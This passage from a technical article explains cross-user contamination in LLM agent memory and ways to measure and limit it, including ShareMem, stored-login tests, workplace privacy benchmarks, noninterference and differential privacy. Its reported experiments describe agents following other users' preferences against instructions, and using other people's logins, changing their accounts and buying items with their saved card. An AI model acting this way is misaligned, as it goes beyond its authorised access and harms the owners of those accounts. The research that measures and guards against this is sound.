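A developer could try to remove such conventions before they enter the store. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each interaction, keeping the basic request and its solution but dropping the user's own definitions, formats and working methods. If the model couldn't separate the two, it stored nothing. The table shows the percentage of runs with contamination before and after the researchers added this step.

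| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 59 → 28 | 89 → 63 | 83 → 0 |
| Data transformation | 69 → 47 | 67 → 7 | 20 → 7 |
| Procedure | 44 → 41 | 64 → 50 | 67 → 7 |
| All | 60 → 41 | 71 → 33 | 57 → 6 |

After cleaning, rates were low on Slack and, for data transformations, on eICU, which also suggests that chance explains little of the original contamination in those cases. On MIMIC-III, the rate stayed at 28% or higher for every type, so chance could have played a larger part there.

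Cleaning worked best on Slack because the shared history was ordinary text. EHRAgent also stores programs, and the cleaning step mostly left those unchanged. For example, one user asked how much a patient's breathing rate had changed and wanted only the size of the change, so the agent's program subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. GPT-4o removed the instruction to give only the size from the stored question but kept the program. A later user who wanted the last reading minus the first therefore got 26 instead of −1.

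A developer could find and delete some conventions in code, such as a call to a rounding function. Procedures are harder to remove because they shape the whole program, including which tables it joins and what it counts. Yang and colleagues suggest having the agent write a new program from the cleaned description, though it would then have to redo much of the work that the memory was meant to save.

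The results probably overstate how well cleaning would work elsewhere. The instructions to GPT-4o named many of the conventions in the test, such as rounding, month-only dates and "zero or nonzero" counts, and listed phrases that introduced them, like "for billing". In real use, cleaning would also have to handle conventions that the developer had not anticipated.

Cleaning can also make users repeat themselves. If the shared store is the only memory, removing the first user's definition of "last year" means she has to explain it again next time.

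### Sharing procedures but not preferences

She wouldn't have to do so with ShareMem, the system Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, because it keeps her preferences in a private store. Each user has a private collection of procedures in addition to the shared one.

The system writes procedures in two stages. After a session, a language model compares what happened with up to five similar procedures in the user's own collection. It can add a procedure, replace one, remove one or change nothing. It is instructed to replace personal details with blanks, so a record of ordering a hot tea without sugar might become a procedure with blanks for temperature and sweetness. Only the accepted changes go on to the second stage, where a language model compares them with up to five similar shared procedures and decides separately how to edit the shared collection.

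When a user makes a request, the system fetches a total of up to five procedures from the private and shared collections, giving priority to those from the same website or type of service. It also fetches up to ten preferences, but only from that user's own store. The agent can search for more preferences as it works. The program sets the user's identity for every search, so the agent cannot request another user's preferences.

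In the earlier notation, ShareMem uses u′ in the read step. The shared procedure includes a step for finding out how the customer likes the tea, and the agent gets the answer from the private store.

This combination seems to help. Hu and colleagues tested it with a 2026 model from Alibaba's Qwen family on MemoryCode, where an agent has to follow each user's coding rules. Adding procedures raised the agent's score by 1.37 points out of 100 when it received only the first ten preferences, and by 9.48 points when it could also search for more. But searching also gives the agent extra turns to work on the task, which may account for part of the larger gain.

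The researchers also compared two-stage writing with a direct method that sends whole sessions straight to the shared collection. Two-stage writing scored 69.3 on average, against 65.6 for the direct method, and used about half as many tokens to build the memory. In one group of 20 users, two-stage writing left only one procedure in the shared collection, while the direct method left 82, yet two-stage writing still scored six points higher. Much of its advantage may therefore come from keeping poor or repetitive procedures out of the agent's input.

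Sharing procedures mainly helps users who lack experience of their own. The Qwen agents' gain of 4.10 percentage points on web navigation, reported earlier, was for users whose own history never covered the website. The gain fell to 1.30 points when users' history covered the website in about half of the tasks, and disappeared when it covered the website in nearly all of them.

Sharing memory also helps less when the shared experience is poor. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with agents' own attempts, many of which contained mistakes, ShareMem's success rate fell by 5.90 points. The rate for agents limited to their own user's experience fell by 1.53 points, so ShareMem did almost no better than those agents. A user can therefore get worse answers because of mistakes in other users' experience, even if the system keeps every preference private.

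### Letting agents see everyone's preferences

The researchers compared ShareMem with the version mentioned earlier that shares everything, including other users' labelled preferences. That version fetches ten preferences, at least seven of them from the current user if enough are available, and the instructions describe the others as weak hints.

The comparison used MemoryCode and VitaBench 2.0. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 tasks, such as ordering food and booking travel, for 56 simulated users. Its scores are the percentage of tasks completed correctly, averaged over three attempts. MemoryCode scores are out of 100.

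| Test | Model | No sharing | Share everything | ShareMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | Qwen 3.6 | 26.9 | 25.9 | 29.1 |
| VitaBench | DeepSeek v4-flash | 22.6 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| VitaBench | Gemma 4 | 18.3 | 18.2 | 19.7 |
| VitaBench | Gemini 3 Flash | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| MemoryCode | Qwen 3.6 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| MemoryCode | DeepSeek v4-flash | 78.4 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| MemoryCode | Gemma 4 | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.6 |
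| MemoryCode | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.1 | 63.0 | 69.0 |

ShareMem has the best average in every row, but some of its leads are tiny, and sharing everything did better on some other VitaBench measures. Compared with ShareMem, sharing everything let DeepSeek complete one more task at least once in three attempts. It also let Gemma complete three more tasks on all three attempts, and Gemini seven more. Gemini completed slightly fewer tasks on all three attempts with ShareMem than with no sharing at all. Sharing everything is therefore not always harmful, at least when the system reserves most of the space for the user's own preferences. Without that reservation, an average of fewer than two of the ten preferences were the user's own, and performance dropped.

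The reservation also makes the comparison harder to interpret. In the share-everything version, other people's preferences can take up to three places that would otherwise go to the current user's preferences. An agent may therefore do worse either because it followed another user's preference or because it never saw one of the current user's.

### Preferences misused despite their labels

Hu and colleagues audited failed tasks from the share-everything version to see whether agents were following the wrong person's preferences. They counted a failure as misuse only if the agent used a specific value from another user's preferences, nothing in the current user's preferences supported that value, and using it directly broke a requirement of the task. A Qwen model screened the failures, then judged the suspicious ones three more times. The strictest count includes only cases where all three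 judgments agreed.

On VitaBench, this check confirmed misuse in 235 of the 6,809 failures in which the agent had seen other users' preferences, or 3.45%. On MemoryCode, the coding test, the figure was 166 of 4,904, or 3.38%. The rates varied a lot between models. In the coding test, Gemma misused another user's preference in 10.69% of such failures, compared with 0.33% for DeepSeek. Also counting cases where only two of the three judgments agreed would raise Gemma's rate to 17.13%.

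In one coding case, the user required function names to end in "_y", while another user required them to include "chx". DeepSeek named the first user's function "fn_gcd_chx", following the other user's rule instead. In another case, the user wanted the names of function inputs to start with "g", but Gemma produced "root_j" and "node_j" because someone else liked names ending in "_j".

The instructions had covered both situations. Under the MemoryCode instructions, other users' rules were not to override the current user's. The VitaBench instructions prohibited the agent from copying another user's exact preferences into its final actions. In the hot milk tea case described earlier, the agent attributed the choice of a hot drink to the customer's own past preference, so it had evidently confused the two people despite seeing the label.

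The true rate of misuse could be higher, because the researchers did not measure how many cases the first screening missed and did not audit successful tasks. It could also be lower, because the same Qwen model did all the judging, so three matching verdicts were not independent.

Misuse also doesn't fully explain why sharing everything scored lower. In the coding test, Gemma had the most misuse and scored furthest below ShareMem, by about 7.6 points. But Gemini scored 6.0 points lower there with confirmed misuse in only 1.22% of the failures. On VitaBench, Gemini had the highest misuse rate, 5.28%, but scored just 0.2 points lower. Part of the gap may arise because the input leaves out some of the user's own preferences.

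### Labelling a preference and withholding it

A label leaves the model to decide, at every request, whether another person's preference applies, and even a model that usually decides correctly will make some mistakes. The 235 confirmed cases are about 2.5% of the four models' 9,252 attempts at VitaBench tasks. If the chance were the same for every task and the mistakes were independent, a user would have a 92% chance of at least one such mistake in 100 tasks.

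Withholding other users' preferences from the model keeps them out of its answers without relying on the model to ignore them. ShareMem searches only the current user's preferences, so deleting user A's preferences from the store would not change user B's search results or, apart from random variation, B's answer. A private adapter offers the same kind of protection if the base model was trained without users' data.

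Keeping another user's preference out of a conversation also avoids having to remove it later. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models and found that they tended to correct planted facts that conflicted with their training, but planted preferences showed no decay over ten turns of conversation. A plausible reason is that training teaches a model many facts about the world but nothing that would contradict a particular user's preference.

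But ShareMem protects only the preference store. A's sessions still help to write the shared procedures, and language models select what to remove from them. The audit covered the share-everything version, so it doesn't show how often a preference ends up in one of ShareMem's shared procedures. The hospital experiments suggest this is a real risk, since a user's preferred method, such as counting each patient once, can be mistaken for part of the task. Once it is in the shared collection, no label shows the agent that it is one user's preference.

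Deleting a harmful record from shared memory may not undo the damage it caused. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a study by Shang and colleagues in which agents learned new skills from the results of using old ones. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance, and also removing every skill derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

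Withholding other users' preferences can also disadvantage a new user. If the agent has no record of his seating preference, other travellers' choices might help it guess. A system could give the agent the most common choice among many users without showing any one person's preference. This approach would have the strengths and weaknesses of a pooled reward model, so the agent should treat the common choice only as a default that the user's own preferences override.

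### Whose password is it?

The wording of a label can make a large difference. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Whose Credential Is It?* using stored logins, which have a clearer owner than most preferences. They used AppWorld, a simulation in which agents can log in to and change 99 people's accounts.

The researchers first filled a shared store with 763 past logins. The five notes the system fetched for a task included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps the task needed, but the agents rarely used one. A DeepSeek model used another user's login in none of 60 tasks when the notes described past sessions, and in three when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

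Misuse became common in a deliberately difficult test. The researchers replaced the user's login for one app with another person's and presented that login as the user's own. Each of the seven models then used the other person's account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed something in it in 4 to 15 runs.

The table shows how some changes to the record affected the number of runs with misuse, out of 35.

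| Record | DeepSeek | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No owner named | 31 | 31 | 28 | 28 |
| Owner's name after the login | 23 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| No owner named, with an added rule to use only the requester's logins | 13 | 25 | 18 | Not tested |
| Owner's name before the login | 4 | 3 | Not tested | Not tested |

The same information therefore worked much better before the login than after it, although the two labels also differed slightly in form. In the main comparison, notes about an earlier session either named no one or included the owner's name in the sentence. Across the seven models, adding the name reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Three models hardly misused either version, so almost all the improvement came from the other four.

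So and colleagues also found that misuse nearly disappeared when the user's own login appeared next to the other person's, falling from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and to none for Sonnet. This may help explain why labels on preferences are less reliable, since a user often has no recorded preference about the choice, as with the flight to Seoul, where the request didn't mention a travel class. Another person's taste may also look like a reasonable guess, while their password is plainly wrong for the task.

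Labels can also be wrong. When the record named the current user as the owner of another person's login and the name came first, DeepSeek used the login in 32 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 30. The system should therefore take the owner's name from the session in which that person logged in. Withholding also depends on the owner's name, because a preference filed under the wrong user will reach the wrong person.

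Naming owners also made memory less useful. When the store contained only the user's own logins, agents given notes with owners' names completed 3 to 5 fewer tasks out of 35 than agents with no memory, depending on the model.

Checking whether the agent completed the task can miss the harm. Three of the models passed AppWorld's official check in 29 runs after using another person's account. In one, DeepSeek bought the user earbuds with someone else's saved card. So and colleagues conclude that naming owners should supplement separate stores for each user, the only arrangement they found that kept other people's logins entirely out of the agent's input.

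### Who may see what

Completely separate memory stores would be too strict for a team whose members need some of each other's information. A colleague who arranges a meeting may need to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make such judgments in 265 invented workplace scenarios, and recorded for each fact whether the task required it and which people could see it.

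Researchers tested eight models in three arrangements, including one agent for everybody and separate agents that exchange messages. Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and the arrangement. The measure is demanding because a run failed if the system used a single inappropriate fact, exposed any fact to the wrong person or missed anything the task required. Runs with one agent for everybody were guaranteed to fail because the researchers counted every restricted fact as exposed.

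Using GPT-5.6 Sol with a separate agent for each user, the researchers gave each agent a private memory store and access to a shared one. The share of needed facts that the agents gathered rose by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points. But the share of restricted facts exposed to the wrong person also rose. Depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy, it was 14.9% to 28.0% without memory and 35.6% to 50.0% with it. Each agent had to decide where to store each fact, and it often put restricted facts in the shared store.

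For these rates, Gupta and colleagues count a fact as exposed once it is in a store that the wrong person's agent can read, even if the agent never uses it. The password experiments show that agents may ignore most of what they can see. The rates are also higher than a single run would give, because a fact counts if it leaked in any of three runs.

The results also indicate which facts a model is likely to misuse. When a single agent had access to everything, it almost never used personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it used 35.7% of the private details attached to relevant facts and 42.9% of the facts designed to look relevant when they were not. Another user's preferences are likely to cause the same problem, because a search for "milk tea" returns preferences about milk tea, including other users'.

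People don't always agree on these judgments either. Human annotators who were asked who should have access to a fact agreed with the benchmark's answer 80.6% of the time. A developer can avoid the judgment for many preferences by keeping them private unless the user chooses to share them. A team could then choose to share a definition of "last year", while one member's preference for rounded costs stayed in her own store.

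### Partitions within one user's memory

Even when each user's memories are kept separate, a model can apply a preference in the wrong situation. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in Language Models via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026 ICML machine learning conference) tested sorting one user's memories by subject instead of giving the model a single list. It measured how often details from one area of life appeared in answers about another. With a fixed set of subjects, this happened less often in six of the seven models tested. When the system could create new subjects as needed, it happened less often in all seven, by about 8% on average.

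The improvement may be small because sorting only put the memories under different headings, and the model still received all of them. The headings also did little to reduce flattery. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), a longer version of the paper, reports that models still deferred to the user's remembered opinions at close to the maximum rate.

A system could go further and fetch only the memories filed under the subject of the question, but it could then miss relevant memories filed under another subject. If it filed a nut allergy under health and searched only under food, the agent could order the user a meal without knowing about the allergy.

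## Measuring and limiting one user's influence on the rest

Researchers have measured leakage between users in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. In the hospital experiments they counted wrong answers, OpenAI counted mentions of goblins, and Sui and colleagues compared gradients. All of these designs could use the test that the definition of contamination suggests, comparing user B's answers with and without user A's data in the system.

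### A test for any design

The basic test has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of users who want opposite things, such as short and long answers. If A and B agreed, A's data might improve B's answers, and a leak would look like a success.
2. Build the system twice, once with A's data and once with the same amount of data from someone who has no strong preference about length. Simply deleting A's data would also change how much data the system has.
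3. Give both versions the same requests from B, and have B compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
4. Build the clean version again with different random choices, and measure how much B's answers differ between the two clean builds.

Each build of a pooled reward model requires a training run. Building a shared memory takes much less compute, because the developer only has to fill the store and run the agent. For private adapters, the developer has to rebuild any shared part that A's data helped train.

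A swap test loads user A's code when answering user B, to measure how much the private part of the system affects the answers. If B's answers barely change, the code has little effect, and B mostly gets what the shared part learned from everyone. A large change shows that the code matters, but the shared part could still be leaking one user's preferences into another's answers.

The developer can also replace B's history with that of another user, preferably one who has done similar tasks. If that history helps B as much as his own does, the system is using histories to learn about the task, not about B. Sui and colleagues used a similar control before building LINEUP.

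### How many prompts and how many builds

Suppose that 10% of B's answers change noticeably between two clean builds, and 16% change between a clean build and one with A's data. With n prompts in each comparison, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.10 × 0.90/n + 0.16 × 0.84/n)

With 300 prompts the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so the 6-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. With 100 prompts the standard error is 4.7 points and the gap is 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the time.

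Even with 300 prompts, a test would pass the threshold only 59% of the time if the true rates are 10% and 16%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 490 prompts in each comparison. A developer who tests 20 pairs of users should also expect about one false alarm at this threshold.

More prompts can't make up for too few builds, because two training runs on the same data produce different models, so the share of changed answers will vary from one pair of builds to the next. If that share has a standard deviation of 4 points across pairs, the standard error of the gap is 6.3 points with 300 prompts, and adding prompts can't reduce it below 5.7. Repeating both comparisons with five independent sets of builds would reduce the standard error from 6.3 to 2.8 points.

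A change isn't necessarily harmful, so B still needs to judge which answers are better. In the example, 48 of 300 answers changed when A's data was present. If B preferred the answer produced without A's data in 33 of those 48 cases, the data probably made his answers worse, because a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

### Planting a preference

A common trait, such as writing short answers, is hard to trace to one user's preferences because every model already writes some short answers. A developer can instead invent a user with an unusual, harmless preference, such as ending every answer with the word "onwards", and check whether it shows up in other users' answers.

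If a clean model ends one answer in 1,000 with "onwards", five such endings in 300 answers would be strong evidence of a leak, since chance would produce that many in fewer than one in 50,000 tests. If none of the 300 answers ends with "onwards", the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. A service that writes a million answers a day could still produce thousands of affected answers daily.

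A developer could also identify the route by planting a different word in each place where the system stores preferences, such as the ratings, the shared memory and the data for an adapter. The developer should do this in a test copy so that no real users get the planted words.

But an invented habit may not spread the way an ordinary preference does. In the MIT experiment on ratings from a single account, it was easier to strengthen something the model already did than to teach it a new claim. The developer should therefore also plant a common preference, such as one for brevity, and compare the lengths of other users' answers.

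### Estimating influence without retraining

Testing the removal of each of 1,000 users separately would take 1,000 training runs, plus repeats to measure the noise. A developer can instead train fewer models, perhaps 64, each on a random half of the users. For each user, the developer then compares the models trained on that user's data with those trained without it. The two groups also differ in which other users they include, which can hide a small effect.

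Influence estimates avoid retraining altogether. They use slopes at the trained model's current weights to predict how much B's loss would change if the developer removed A's data and retrained:

change in B's loss ≈ g_B · H⁻¹G_A

Here G_A is the sum of the loss gradients for A's examples, and g_B is the gradient of B's loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describe how quickly its slopes change as the weights change. A positive result means that removing A's data would make the model worse for B. For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods approximate it. The crudest methods replace H with a constant, which leaves the inner product of A's and B's gradients.

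This works, for example, in a pooled reward model with a single adjustable number. Suppose short answers win 66 of 100 comparisons, so the best-fitting gap between the scores is log(66/34) = 0.66. One user supplied 10 of those 66 choices. Her gradients add up to 10 × (0.66 − 1) = −3.4, and H is 100 × 0.66 × 0.34 = 22.4. Removing her choices changes the gap by an estimated −3.4/22.4, or −0.15, which gives a new gap of 0.51. Retraining without her would give log(56/34), or 0.50, so the estimate is close.

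Now suppose the developer removes a group that supplied 40 of the 66 choices. The estimate gives a gap of 0.06, still slightly in favour of short answers. The true gap is log(26/34), or −0.27, so the retrained model would favour long ones. The estimate fails because the slopes change a lot when the gap moves this far.

Estimates have further errors in large networks, because training rarely ends exactly at a minimum and different runs end at different weights. Rough estimates may still be useful, since Nadaf's gradient calculations predicted fairly well which answers would change most. A sensible plan is to use estimates to find the pairs of users most likely to affect each other, and then retrain for those pairs.

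### Detecting whether a user's data was present

User inference is a way of finding out whether a model trained on a particular person's data. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, used it on small language models that they had fine-tuned on text from many users. An attacker needs a few samples of the person's writing, which don't have to come from the training data, and calculates

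T = (1/m) Σ log(p(xᵢ)/p_ref(xᵢ))

The samples are x₁ to x_m, p is the probability the fine-tuned model gives each one, and p_ref is the probability from a reference model not trained on this person's data. A high T suggests that the fine-tuning included the person's data, because fine-tuning made writing like theirs more probable. Kandpal and colleagues used the original model, before fine-tuning, as the reference. Earlier attacks required training many models for comparison, which the researchers consider infeasible for large language models.

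The attack's score is the chance that a randomly chosen user from the training data gets a higher T than a randomly chosen user from outside it. Guessing would score 50%. The attack scored 88% on emails from 136 Enron employees, 66% on articles from 2,839 news sites (each treated as a user), and 56% on comments from 5,194 Reddit users. It works best on users who supply a large share of the data or write distinctively.

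Kandpal and colleagues also created planted users by inserting the same phrase into all of a real user's texts. A five-token phrase raised the score on news from 63% to 69%. Limiting each planted user to five documents instead of 100 cut the score from 77% to almost chance, which supports the earlier idea of capping each user's contribution. Clipping, which shrinks unusually large gradients, didn't help because the planted users' gradients were no larger than other users'.

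A developer can use this attack as an audit that needs few resources, but it doesn't measure contamination. A model might recognise A's email signature even though A's data has no effect on B's answers. It might also give B short answers because thousands of people like them, even though the attack can't detect A's data.

### Ruling out influence altogether

A stricter approach is to design the system so that A's actions can't affect B at all. Computer scientists call this property noninterference, and the idea comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). As Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a set of lecture notes, explains, one group of users does not interfere with another if the following holds for every possible sequence of commands w:

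what the other group sees after w = what it sees after w with the first group's commands removed

This resembles the comparison in the definition of contamination, but it forbids helpful changes as well as harmful ones. It also covers every possible sequence, so no finite set of tests can prove it.

A developer can prove it from the system's design. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives three conditions that are together sufficient. For users A and B, they are:

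- B's outputs depend only on B's view of the system, meaning the part of its state that can affect him.
- No action by A changes B's view.
- If two states look the same to B, they still look the same to him after any single action.

A memory with a private store for each user can meet these conditions. A shared pool violates the condition on A's actions as soon as A writes a record that B's agent can read, and a shared network violates it at the first training step on A's ratings.

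Rushby also studies policies that let information pass from one party to another only through a trusted component, such as an encryption device. ShareMem has a similar structure, with a language model as the only route from a user's sessions to the shared procedures. A proof could show that no other route exists. But Rushby treats the trusted component's own behavior as a separate problem, so even with such a proof, the language model could still let a preference through.

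Noninterference is harder to define for systems that make random choices, as language models usually do, because the developer would have to compare the probabilities of B's possible answers instead of single answers. The developer must also decide what counts as an output. For example, response time might count, since loading A's adapter could make B wait longer without changing his answer.

### Differential privacy

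Any useful amount of learning from A's data in shared weights violates noninterference. Differential privacy allows A to have an effect but limits its size. A training procedure M satisfies it if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set of outcomes S. At the user level, D and D′ are the same except for one user's entire data. S could be all the trained models that give B a short answer about mortgages, and Pr is the probability over the random choices in training. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one user's data can multiply that probability, and δ (delta) is a small allowance on top. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ exchanged.

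With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one user's data can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e, or about 2.72. An outcome with a 10% chance could rise to 27%. If B had a 50% chance of getting a short answer without A's data, adding A's data could change that chance to between 18% and 82%, which is a weak guarantee. With ε = 0.1, the range would be 45% to 55%.

The guarantee is much weaker for groups. If 100 users act together, the limit becomes 100ε, so with ε = 1 they could multiply a probability by up to e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Because no probability can exceed 1, a limit that large doesn't constrain any outcome of practical interest. To keep the group from multiplying a probability by more than 2.72, each user's ε would have to be 0.01.

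*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers usually set δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of people. With δ = 1/n, a system could publish all the data of one randomly chosen person and still satisfy the definition. The paper also notes that anything computed from a private result, without going back to the data, is equally private, but that privacy loss accumulates when a developer uses the same data repeatedly. If a company released 33 models in a week, each with ε = 0.1 for the same users, simple addition would give a total ε of 3.3, which allows one user's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 27. More careful accounting can give a lower total.

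Developers usually meet the limit by adding noise. Suppose 1,000 users vote on whether their shared default should be short or long answers, and the system chooses short if more than 500 want it. If exactly 500 others want short answers, A's vote decides the default for everyone. To get ε = 0.1, the system can add random noise from a Laplace distribution to the count. The noise is symmetric around zero and has an average size of 10 votes. A's vote then raises the chance of a short default only from 50% to 55%.

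### Leaving out A's own answers

If the inequality covered every answer the system gives, A's own answers could barely depend on A's data, which would rule out personalization. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, faced the same difficulty with systems that recommend an action to each of many people. A good recommendation for A has to depend on what A wants. They therefore introduced joint differential privacy, which leaves A's own result out of the comparison:

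Pr[M₋A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M₋A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M₋A is the set of results that everyone except A receives, and D and D′ differ only in A's data. The condition must hold for every user A. Because it covers the other users' results as a group, those users can learn little about A even if they pool their results, as long as A keeps her own result private.

This is close to what an assistant with many users needs, because A's answers can depend on her data as much as she likes while other users' answers barely depend on it. Private adapters on a base model trained without users' data satisfy the condition with ε = 0, as long as the system always loads the right adapter and A's requests don't otherwise affect other people's answers.

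### Testing a claimed limit

The with-and-without test can also check a developer's claim about ε. Suppose that B gets a short answer in 30% of builds with A's data and 10% of builds without it. If δ is zero, the inequality requires

0.30 ≤ e^ε × 0.10

so e^ε is at least 3, and ε is at least ln 3, or 1.10. A claim that ε = 1 would therefore be false.

This calculation assumes that the two rates are exact. With 100 builds of each kind, the developer could be 95% confident only that ε is at least 0.54. With 1,000 of each, the figure would be 0.92, still too low to refute the claim. The developer has to count builds, not prompts, because the probabilities in the definition include the randomness of training. The test therefore takes a lot of compute for large models, but it is practical for a shared memory, which can be built without training.

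A low result doesn't prove that a system is private, since testing another user or outcome might reveal a larger effect. Only a mathematical proof about the procedure can establish an upper limit. If a shared record caused an error in 60% of runs and the error never happened without it, the differential privacy inequality would hold only if δ was at least 0.6, whatever the value of ε.

### A private shared part with personal weights

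*Private Model Personalization Revisited* (Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily, 2025) shows how to learn something useful from everyone under such a limit. Its model has the same structure as SharedRep-RLHF, but with separate weights for each user instead of each group. A shared table U reduces d features to k traits, and user i has a list vᵢ of k weights on those traits.

Training takes place in rounds. The server sends the current U to all n users, and each user finds the vᵢ that best fits one batch of their own data. They then calculate, on a separate batch, how U should change, and send that gradient to the server. The server shrinks any gradient longer than a limit ψ, averages the gradients, adds random noise and updates U. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation of

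C ψ √(T log(1/δ)) / (nε)

where T is the number of rounds and C is a constant. More users mean less noise, because each one has a smaller effect on the average.

After the last round, the server sends everyone the final U. Each user then uses data they had kept back to fit a final vᵢ, which they share with nobody. User A's data can affect user B's model only through U, which is private, so the privacy guarantee for A's data also covers B's model. But the server receives each user's gradient before adding the noise, so this protects users from one another, not from the company running the server.

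Snedeker and colleagues bound the average error above that of the best model of this form. If users' weights and the random errors in the data are of ordinary size, and no trait dominates the others, the bound is roughly

d²k/(n²ε²s⁴) + d/(nms⁴) + k/m

where m is the number of examples per user. (It leaves out constants and logarithms.) The terms are the cost of privacy, the cost of learning U from limited data, and the cost of learning each person's own k numbers. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 makes the privacy term 100 times larger, and having ten times as many users cancels that out. In theory, this term is smaller than in the best earlier method by a factor of about dk. That would be 100 in the paper's simulation, which had 50 features, two traits and 20,000 users with ten examples each.

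A user who joins later can download U and fit their own k numbers. The theorem covers them if the same k traits describe their preferences, and the last term then depends on how many examples they have.

The quantity s measures how large users' weights are, on average, in the direction where they are smallest. This matters for someone like D, who liked brief answers and mildly disliked formal ones while everyone else weighed brevity and formality equally. If one user in 1,000 is like D, the factor 1/s⁴ is about 9,000 times as large as when half of users are. Privacy makes the problem worse because it prevents any single user from noticeably changing U. If D is the only person with her tastes, a private system can't learn the trait she needs from her data.

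The theorem also requires the features to be uncorrelated and equally variable, without extreme values, and each person's ratings to be a weighted sum of the features plus independent noise. The algorithm minimises squared errors in numerical ratings instead of fitting choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Snedeker and colleagues list logistic loss, which that formula uses, as an open problem. They have a separate result for yes-or-no labels, but the number of candidate tables its procedure searches grows exponentially with table size, so it is not practical for large problems.

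### The cost in language models

Recent measurements of private language models mostly cover single examples or passages, not everything one user contributed. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with a billion weights, guarantees ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a user's writing filled 50 sequences, the limit for that user would be ε ≤ 100, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

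Even this level of protection greatly reduced VaultGemma's performance. It scored 39.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, compared with 61.0% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, it scored 11.2% against 39.8%. Its developers judged it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. They also found no sign that it had memorised its training text, but detected some memorisation in every non-private Gemma model they tested.

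Fine-tuning an existing model privately can reduce accuracy less, but the results vary a lot between models. The table shows accuracy figures from *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) for sorting news by topic and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Task | Not private | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | News topics | 90.1% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
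| Llama 3.2 1B | Sentence pairs | 79.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | News topics | 92.6% | 87.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sentence pairs | 87.2% | 79.6% | 78.9% |

Relaxing the limit from ε = 3 to ε = 8 recovered little, because most of the loss had already occurred at ε = 8. *DP-SelFT* (2026), which proposes training only selected layers, also reports that private fine-tuning still often makes models much less useful.

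Protecting whole users normally requires more noise than protecting individual examples. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that example-level privacy gives weaker protection to people who contribute more records. One remedy is to cap each user at ten examples and set ε to 0.3 per example, which gives each user an ε of about 3 but requires much more noise. Another is to limit the length of each user's combined gradient, as Snedeker and colleagues do.

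Private training also takes more computing power, because it uses large batches to reduce the effect of the noise. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences per batch. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiment on Enron emails, private fine-tuning took 24 hours instead of 1.5. It reduced the user inference score from 88.1% to between 64.7% and 67.9%, even though it protected individual examples rather than users. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) found that well-chosen settings gave similar results to baseline settings with 5 to 100 times less computing power.

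User-level privacy is most practical for a company with millions of users, because the noise shrinks as the number of users grows. The company could also apply the limit only to a small shared part, such as the table U or a reward model trained on ratings, and train the rest of the system on data that doesn't come from users.

### What privacy leaves to the majority

Differential privacy limits one person's influence on everyone else, but a majority can still impose its preferences. In the vote on a shared default, suppose 700 of the 1,000 users want short answers. With ε = 0.1, the noise would make long answers the default only about once in a billion votes, so the other 300 users would almost certainly get answers they don't want.

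A smaller ε doesn't solve this. To limit the combined influence of the 700 users to a factor of 2.72, the system would need an ε of 1/700 for each, and noise with an average size of 700 votes. The default would then be short 62% of the time, so the developer would learn very little from the vote about what people want. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) notes that differential privacy does not address fairness or representativeness.

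A developer can still measure the majority's influence by treating the whole group as user A in the with-and-without test. Leaving out everyone who prefers short answers takes one extra training run, plus repeats, instead of one for each person. The effect should also be much easier to detect. In the earlier 70/30 example, with a weak penalty on changing the assistant, the minority got short answers 99.9% of the time. Without the majority's ratings, they would almost always have got long ones.
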